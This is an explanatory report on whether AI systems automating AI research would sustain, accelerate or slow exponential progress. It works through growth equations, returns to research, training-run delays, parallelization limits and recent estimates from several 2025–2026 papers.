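# Whether AI Automation of AI Research Would Produce Sustained Exponential Progress

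## What the question means and what goes into AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how people and AI agents divide this work in its *Technical primer* of November 2026. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which results to follow up.

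This delegation creates a possible feedback loop, since better AI can do more research and more research can produce better AI. Experts disagree about whether the loop would sustain the exponential pace of recent years, accelerate it, or lose momentum. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the question with company researchers, academics and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid automation and very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other, usually by predicting that a bottleneck would soon disappear or that one would soon appear.

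### What researchers do and what they use up

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text or solves problems well. AI research is mostly the search for better ways to do this. Toner and colleagues divide the work between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, collect data and build simulated environments for training models.

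A researcher may suspect that a change in the training procedure would let a model learn more from the same text. She or an AI agent codes the change and trains a few small models with and without it. Many ideas fail at this stage. If the change helps, the team tries it on larger models, because a trick that helps a small model may do little for a big one. If they improve too, the change goes into the final training run, which produces the model that the company will use and sell. That run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

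All this takes labour, data and a great deal of computation, or "compute" for short. The labour can be human or artificial. The compute has three uses:

- Experimental compute goes on testing research ideas.
- Training compute goes on the final run.
- Inference compute goes on running finished models, including the models that act as researchers.

Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only about 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Running AI researchers would draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that uses more chips for that has fewer left for the experiments those researchers want to do.

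Data is the hardest input to count. Models have learned mainly from internet text and demonstrations by human experts, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can get around this limit by learning from those of their own attempts that pass an automatic check. AI can also help create the exercises they practice on. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have built alone. Models can't get around the limit this way in biology and other fields where the check is a slow laboratory experiment.

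### Measuring progress

Researchers measure much of the progress in methods as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Suppose a company needs 1,000 units of compute to train a model that reaches a certain test score. If its researchers find methods a year later that need only 500 units, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Suppose the company has also bought more chips and can now use 3,000 units in a training run. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is then 3,000 × 2 = 6,000 units. The new model should be about as good as one trained by the old methods with 6,000 units.

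Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026. A company can use such a gain to get a model of the same quality for less money or a better model for the same money.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it handles new abilities badly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model to hold a useful conversation. It is hard to say how much compute that change was worth. Second, the multiplication is accurate only if a better method helps equally at every size of training run. Some improvements are scale-dependent, which means they bring a large benefit only in large runs and are worth much less if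 training compute does not grow.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The argument for an explosive feedback loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

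Good did consider cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. This was a guess about a single step, and Good did not ask what later steps would cost.

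The omission matters because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The first machine might design a successor 10 points better on some scale of ability, that successor might design one 8 points better still, and each later gain might also be four-fifths of the one before. Every machine would then design a better one, as Good required, but the gains would never total more than 50 points. For an explosion, machines must get better at finding improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that.

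The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), treats this as an open quantitative question and presents arguments on both sides. In much of computer science, each equal gain in performance requires several times more computing power than the one before, which suggests that progress would fizzle out. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests an explosion. Neither argument rests on measurements of AI research.

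### Three outcomes

Suppose that AI systems have taken over the research, that the number of chips and the human staff stay fixed, and that algorithmic efficiency triples in the first year. It might then go on in any of these ways (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth fades | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 200%, 100%, 50%, about 22% |
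| Growth stays constant | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 200% every year |
| Growth rises | 1 | 3 | 12 | 72 | 720 | 200%, 300%, 500%, 900% |

"Exponential" means growing by a constant percentage, although people often use the word for any alarming increase. The middle row of the table shows sustained exponential progress. The bottom row shows self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage itself rises even though nobody adds chips or people. In the top row, efficiency still grows elevenfold in four years.

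With chips and people fixed, the percentage in the middle row stays constant only if the extra research power from each improvement exactly offsets the extra difficulty of the next. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a "knife-edge". A process close to this balance would drift away from it slowly, so a few years of data could look exponential even if the percentage was rising or falling. If AI progress stays exponential for decades, it will more likely be because people keep adding chips than because this balance holds.

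### Why the past trend does not settle the question

AI has improved at a roughly exponential rate for more than a decade, but its inputs were also growing exponentially, which makes it risky to extrapolate the trend. In figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute in notable training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. One common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

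Effective compute was therefore growing twelve- to fifteenfold a year, the product of the last two figures. If training compute stopped growing and researchers kept tripling efficiency every year, effective compute would grow only threefold a year. So even steady exponential progress in software would feel like a marked slowdown to anyone used to the past rate.

Efficiency can keep tripling every year even as each tripling gets harder, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Suppose a company's 100 researchers triple efficiency in the first year, 300 triple it again in the second, and 900 triple it again in the third. Efficiency has grown exponentially, but the third tripling took nine times as much work as the first. If the company had stayed at 100 researchers, the second tripling would have taken three years and the third nine.

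If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, better algorithms expand the research workforce in place of hiring. When efficiency triples, the same chips can run about three times as many AI researchers, provided that the compute needed to run models falls about as fast as the compute needed to train them, which Forethought expects for language models. The next tripling is three times as hard, but three times as many researchers work on it, so it again takes a year.

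Small changes in the assumed difficulty shift this balance. If each tripling needs only twice the work of the one before, the triplings take 12 months, then 8, then a little over 5. If each needs four times the work, they take 12 months, then 16, then 21. Economists measure the balance with the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the example, *r* is 1 when the work triples each time, about 1.6 when it doubles and about 0.8 when it quadruples. As Chan and colleagues explain, after full automation progress slows down if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1. This simple version counts only researchers' work and leaves out experiments, which also need chips. Much of the dispute is about the role of those experiments.

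### Automating research and accelerating progress

Whether AI can do all the research and whether progress will accelerate are separate questions, though Good went straight from the first to the second. Cunningham and colleagues define a term for each. AI research is *automatable* when AI systems, working on their own, can make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. This describes what AI can do, and companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to increase the growth rate of progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

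Full automation, where AI can do every task of AI research at least as well as people and at no greater cost, could still bring an enormous jump in speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Research might well go much faster in the first year than it ever had before, but if *r* is below 1, it would not speed up again in the second. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants considered this kind of "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the work while capabilities level off. Conversely, a strong enough feedback loop could raise the growth rate while people still did some of the tasks.

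The phrase "intelligence explosion" also causes confusion because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case where capabilities become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a much milder case, years of advances within months or less. An author can consistently expect the milder kind of explosion and reject the mathematical one.

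### The three loops

The feedback loop described so far runs only through software. AI can also increase computing power, both by helping engineers design better chips and by contributing to growth in companies' spending on chips, which makes three feedback loops.

In the **software loop**, AI improves algorithms, and the same chips then run more or better AI researchers. This is the fast loop because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, and refinements to an existing model or its surrounding tools can come within weeks of each other. A new model takes longer because its training run lasts months. Chan and colleagues see possible ways around that delay, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these can go.

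In the **chip technology loop**, AI improves chip designs, and each new chip supplies more computation. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so the loop is not new. AI may shorten the design work a good deal, but hardware improvements usually also depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

In the **chip production loop**, AI raises a company's revenue, or the output of the whole economy, and some of that money is spent on more chips. A more capable model earns more revenue, which the company can spend on a larger training run that produces a still more capable model. This can happen without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within single companies. However, AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money, so investors' expectations matter more than current sales.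 One company can grow quickly by outbidding others for existing chips, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new chip factories, data centres and power plants.

The strength of a feedback loop is separate from the time each cycle takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, while warning that an intelligence explosion need not resemble one. Each neutron in that reaction led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. The prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, produced an average of only 0.9946 by themselves, too few to sustain the reaction. If they had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research could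 be in a similar position, with a software loop slightly too weak to sustain itself and chip loops that make up the difference. Progress would then continue, but only about as fast as people can build factories and power plants.

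## Theory: AI researchers improving software on a fixed number of chips

Most models of the software loop start from an equation that an economist wrote for human research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a fault in the growth models of the time. Those models implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing at a faster rate, which did not fit the record of the industrialised countries. Jones's version allows for research getting harder as it advances. Applied to AI software, it is:

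dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. The shape of the growth depends on λ and β.

λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes try the same idea, and large teams spend more of their time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast. In Jones's model λ is never higher than 1.

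β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, the exponent 1−β means that doubling A less than doubles the speed of progress. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate and makes the effect easier to see:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ / A^β

If L stays constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. For example, if β is 1 and a company keeps the same 100 researchers, they add the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, so annual growth falls from 100% to 50%, 33% and 25%.

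The company can prevent this by hiring. The growth rate stays constant if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that efficiency doubles λ/β times each time the workforce doubles. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. If *r* is 1.2, a workforce that grows by 50% a year can raise efficiency by about 63% a year indefinitely. Jones similarly concluded that an economy's long-run growth rate depends on how fast its population grows.

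### Replacing the human researchers

Once AI does the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual way to model this, which is to write the workforce as L = C · A, where C is the compute for running AI researchers. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is then:

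(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now speeds up research by adding workers (λ) and slows it down because the easier ideas are gone (β). With C fixed, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (*r* above 1), fades if λ is smaller (*r* below 1) and stays exponential only if they are equal. With human researchers, *r* affects only how fast technology grows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that once AI does the research, *r* also determines what type of growth follows.

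The number of chips changes the pace of growth but not its type. With twice as much compute, a company's efficiency grows 2^λ times as fast at any given level of efficiency, but λ−β, which determines the type of growth, is the same. (If the number of chips kept multiplying, efficiency could keep growing exponentially even with *r* below 1.) Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same result with a different model. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. If capability in his model is the logarithm of A, this number is λ/β, the same as *r*. More compute, money or staff can speed up progress in his model without moving the number across 1.

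He adds that spillovers between companies complicate measuring *r* inside any one of them. Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sometimes use each other's tools, so an improvement at one raises productivity at others. As a result, *r* can be above 1 for the whole industry even if it is below 1 for every company taken alone.

Writing L as C · A is a simplification that leaves out experiments and assumes that AI does every research task and that better software brings more AI researchers but not smarter ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he also warns that efficiency might rise enormously without making a system good at everything. Recent training methods depend heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and unlimited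 compute might not help much with other tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and efficiency first doubles 12 months after full automation. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2 and 1.23 times as long if *r* is 0.7.

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 70 months |
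| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 363 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little under six years in the top row and about thirty in the bottom row, although progress starts at the same speed in every row and hardly differs in the first two years.

At an *r* of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 93 months in total. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Software on a fixed number of chips must have some physical limit, and Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches that limit, reaching zero there. The useful prediction is that growth speeds up until something missing from the equation stops it. Nobody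 knows how far beyond the first fully automated systems software would get before then.

The example assumes a higher λ than Jones allows. With β at 1, an *r* of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. A λ of 1 and a β of about 0.83 give the same *r*, but each doubling then takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and all of them together take about 110 months. So *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

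Forethought uses a λ of 1 and a much faster start, with software efficiency first doubling in one month. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even though progress slows in the second case, software becomes about thirty times as efficient in just under a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to what leading AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together.

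### The knife-edge

Growth is exponential only if λ and β are exactly equal, and there is no reason for them to match because they measure unrelated things. λ depends on how well researchers divide up their work, and β depends on how many good ideas remain. If both are 0.7, growth is exponential. If λ is 0.72 instead, growth eventually explodes, and if it is 0.68, growth eventually fades.

This acceleration can take a very long time to become noticeable, though. With λ at 0.72 and β at 0.7, the pace of progress doubles only after efficiency has doubled 50 times, which would make software about a million billion times as efficient. Software could well reach its physical limits before anyone noticed the acceleration. An *r* of exactly 1 is very unlikely, but an *r* close enough to 1 for progress to look exponential for as long as it lasts is much less unlikely.

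Forethought suggests that people might also deliberately hold growth near the knife-edge. They could slow AI research when it seemed to be accelerating out of control and remove the barriers when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Governments could also adopt steady exponential growth as a target, and policy would then keep growth exponential whatever the value of *r*.

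### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Forethought uses it for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. They are equal in the worked example because β is 1, but they usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Forethought's ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation, in which the speed of progress is always some fixed power of A. His counterexample is:

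dA/dt = A · log(A)

The percentage growth rate here is log(A), which rises by the same amount with every doubling of A. In the standard equation with *r* above 1, each doubling instead multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If A starts at 2 in the log(A) version and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 7, 5 and 3.9 months. The doubling times keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite.

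Ord gives one way this could happen. If there are A AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to log(A), then their total output is proportional to A · log(A). He admits that this case is narrow, and that duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily make growth fall outside it.

Growth can be unmanageable even without an asymptote. In the worked example with an *r* of 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite at month 93. By then, efficiency on the A · log(A) curve would have doubled more than 200 times. No real software could improve that much, so the difference between the two equations doesn't matter in practice.

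Ord's result limits what measurements of *r* can show. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on how it behaves at all higher levels of AI capability, but measurements cover only the range that AI has already passed through. Ord accepts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one, but neither is conclusive.

Whether capability grows exponentially can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained points at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because its unit is an amount of computation, but intelligence has no such natural unit.

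### The time for one trip around the loop

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, someone has to test the idea, build it into a model and put the model to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and his main result is that an asymptote is impossible unless the generation time approaches zero.

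If each trip takes six months, only finitely many trips can happen by any given date. Each adds a finite amount to efficiency, so efficiency stays finite even if the gains grow enormously from one trip to the next. An asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

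Generation times differ widely. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, a better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, and he thinks it very unlikely that the time for the whole process could shrink towards zero.

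He sketches what might happen if the trips stopped getting shorter at some minimum length. In this scenario, progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the trips get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the trips reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the possible improvements run out.

That would be a period of sustained exponential progress without human help. It requires a minimum generation time, and it also requires every trip to improve A by the same percentage, as Ord assumes. In the standard equation with an *r* of 1.2, the percentage would rise. A trip that brought a 10% gain at first would bring 20% once efficiency had risen 32-fold, so growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote. With an *r* below 1, the percentage would fall and growth would fade.

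Burtsev calculates how much a delay limits the loop. However much research is done, each cycle can multiply a small extra gain in capability by at most his reproduction number. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes half a year, the extra gain can become at most 1.44 times as large in a year. Burtsev also allows for research getting harder as an approach runs out of ideas. The reproduction number can then start above 1, so that the loop amplifies itself for a while, and later fall below 1 until a breakthrough opens up new ideas.

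Feedback can speed up progress even if the number never exceeds 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number stays below 1 throughout, and AI reaches his threshold for superintelligence after 74 years, compared with 96 years without feedback. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these times are not forecasts.

### Training runs

Training a new model takes months and is probably the longest unavoidable wait in the software loop. Chan and colleagues cite Emberson and Edelman, who concluded in 2025 that the largest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

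Forethought proposes several ways around the wait for training runs. AI researchers could refine existing models and the tools around them. They might also learn to modify parts of a finished model directly, or find a kind of AI that needs little training. Otherwise, companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Companies have good reason to do this when any model is soon out of date.

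Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this delay slows acceleration. As its middle case, it assumes that without retraining, efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast, as in the worked example with an *r* of 1.2. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if the loop is very strong. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research without retraining, two would be needed with it.

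This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while a run still takes 100 days and software improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, where the pace of improvement doubles after every three doublings of efficiency, efficiency goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, it takes 10 months with retraining. Training runs delay the explosion in these models but never prevent it. Forethought describes this as a rough note, and the exact number of months matters less than the comparison between the cases with and without retraining.

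That conclusion depends on companies always being able to use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought concedes that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread a run across enough chips. Ord expects training runs to reach a minimum length that no further improvement can reduce. The time training takes is therefore weak evidence that progress won't accelerate at all, but much stronger evidence that the acceleration will end before the equation breaks down.

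### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also makes the strong assumption that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor however large the workforce already is. With a λ of 0.7, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, and so does going from a billion to two billion. Under this assumption, a large enough workforce could make any advance in an afternoon. This hardly matters for human researchers, because their number never grows fast enough to approach such sizes, but an AI workforce might double every few months.

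Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the assumption can't be right. He imagines a factory where engineers are trying to build robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps must wait for others. Better tools might raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once.

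AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Trammell's term for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once is "parallelization technology". One example is the software that companies have developed for running teams of AI agents. At any moment this technology sets a ceiling on the useful workforce, and researchers beyond the ceiling add nothing. He describes three cases:

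- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology that the researchers are improving, progress still explodes, only more slowly.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may lift the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Jones's equation, a rising ceiling could make growth exponential even when *r* is well above 1. Suppose that *r* is 1.2 and the ceiling rises by 50% a year. The useful workforce then also grows by 50% a year, and efficiency grows by about 63% a year, as it would if the number of human researchers grew by 50% a year. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers grows at the same rate as efficiency, which is faster than the ceiling rises, so the ceiling keeps limiting the useful workforce. If *r* is below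 1, efficiency grows more slowly than the ceiling, so the ceiling soon stops limiting the workforce and growth fades as in the standard model.

Sustained exponential progress on fixed chips would therefore require the ceiling to rise at a steady rate, but it would not require *r* to be exactly 1. Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is a research problem too. If the growing AI workforce keeps getting better at solving it, the ceiling will rise faster each year and progress can accelerate again.

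There are good reasons to expect a high ceiling on how many AI researchers can usefully work together. New copies of a model can start with the same training and information, so they don't need years of education or time to settle in. They can share code, experiment records and results in a form that other copies can use immediately. Trammell thinks the change from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot. But he expects this to happen only once, and a workforce that kept growing would reach the new ceiling too.

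Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams now vary much less in their thinking than human teams of the same size, although he expects further training to change this eventually. AI could also speed up research in ways that the ceiling doesn't affect, for example if each researcher gets better at choosing which ideas to test.

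Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion of technology. He objects to the usual evidence for one, especially for its date, because estimates of *r* from past data provide little information about how many researchers can work at once. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

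## Theory: when AI does only part of the research

Most models of the software loop start when AI can do every research task. AI companies have not reached that point. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the company's AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Two models from 2026 use data on recent progress to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself while people still do some of the work.

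### More tasks or cheaper work

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, begins by objecting that the standard equation adds up labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds it implausible that either the students or many copies of a weak AI model could do this.

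He therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, so it rises when a model can design an experiment for the first time. *Efficiency* is how much research output a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks, so it rises when a model writes better code with the same compute. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

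A third quantity is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When σ is 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) had already modeled research in any field using much the same three quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

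The table applies Tadepalli's formula, with his σ of 0.61, to an invented company with 100 human researchers. Each entry expresses the company's total research effort as the number of human researchers needed to do the same research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 540 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 6,400 |
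| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 |

If AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises the total only from 420 to 540. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise it above about 590, because 100 people still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some tasks become very cheap, the remaining ones determine the overall pace.

Extending AI to more tasks is not enough either. In the middle column, the total rises to 1,000 when AI can do 90% of tasks and then stops rising, because the company has only 900 researchers' worth of AI labour and 100 human researchers. Beyond that point, the same chips are spread over more tasks. With chips and staff fixed, the total can grow further only if efficiency improves.

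Both kinds of progress also have to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Acceleration can sustain itself only if two inequalities hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

As in the standard equation, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. A now stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ (mu) percent.

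The inequality for efficiency, λη > β, requires each advance to add AI labour faster than it makes the next advance harder to find. The inequality for capability, λμ > (1−σ)β, requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough that human work does not become the limit. A higher σ makes this inequality easier to satisfy, since plentiful AI output can then partly make up for scarce human output. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if both inequalities hold.

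Dividing each left-hand side by the right-hand side gives two returns, and both must be above 1. The efficiency returns, λη/β, correspond to *r*. The capability returns are λμ/((1−σ)β). The smaller return determines what happens in the long run, as *r* does in the standard equation.

In this model, progress can explode even though some tasks are always left to humans. Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from earlier work on both hardware and software. Tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

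### What recent trends imply

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates in natural logarithms. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and staff at leading companies by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. He uses the time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software, because the question is what happens without more chips. He then looks at how working hours are spread over short and long tasks in the collection used to measure time horizons. In the tail of that distribution, each doubling of the horizon brings about 60% of the remaining work within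 AI's reach, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. The capability returns are:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

With unrounded inputs the result is 3.45. Both returns are above 1, but their 95% ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence.

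The median of the smaller return is 0.99, almost exactly the value at which progress would stay exponential, but the range around it, 0.44 to 2.21, is much too wide to support a prediction of that outcome.

The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the five other inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

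The baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The estimate with half the weight is based on falling prices of openly available models and implies that efficiency roughly triples each year. Two others, from language models and image recognition, are a little lower. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at every size of training run and comes to about 9% a year, which would put the efficiency returns near 0.1. The efficiency returns also fall, to 0.8, if experimental compute counts as a research input alongside staff, because that raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year.

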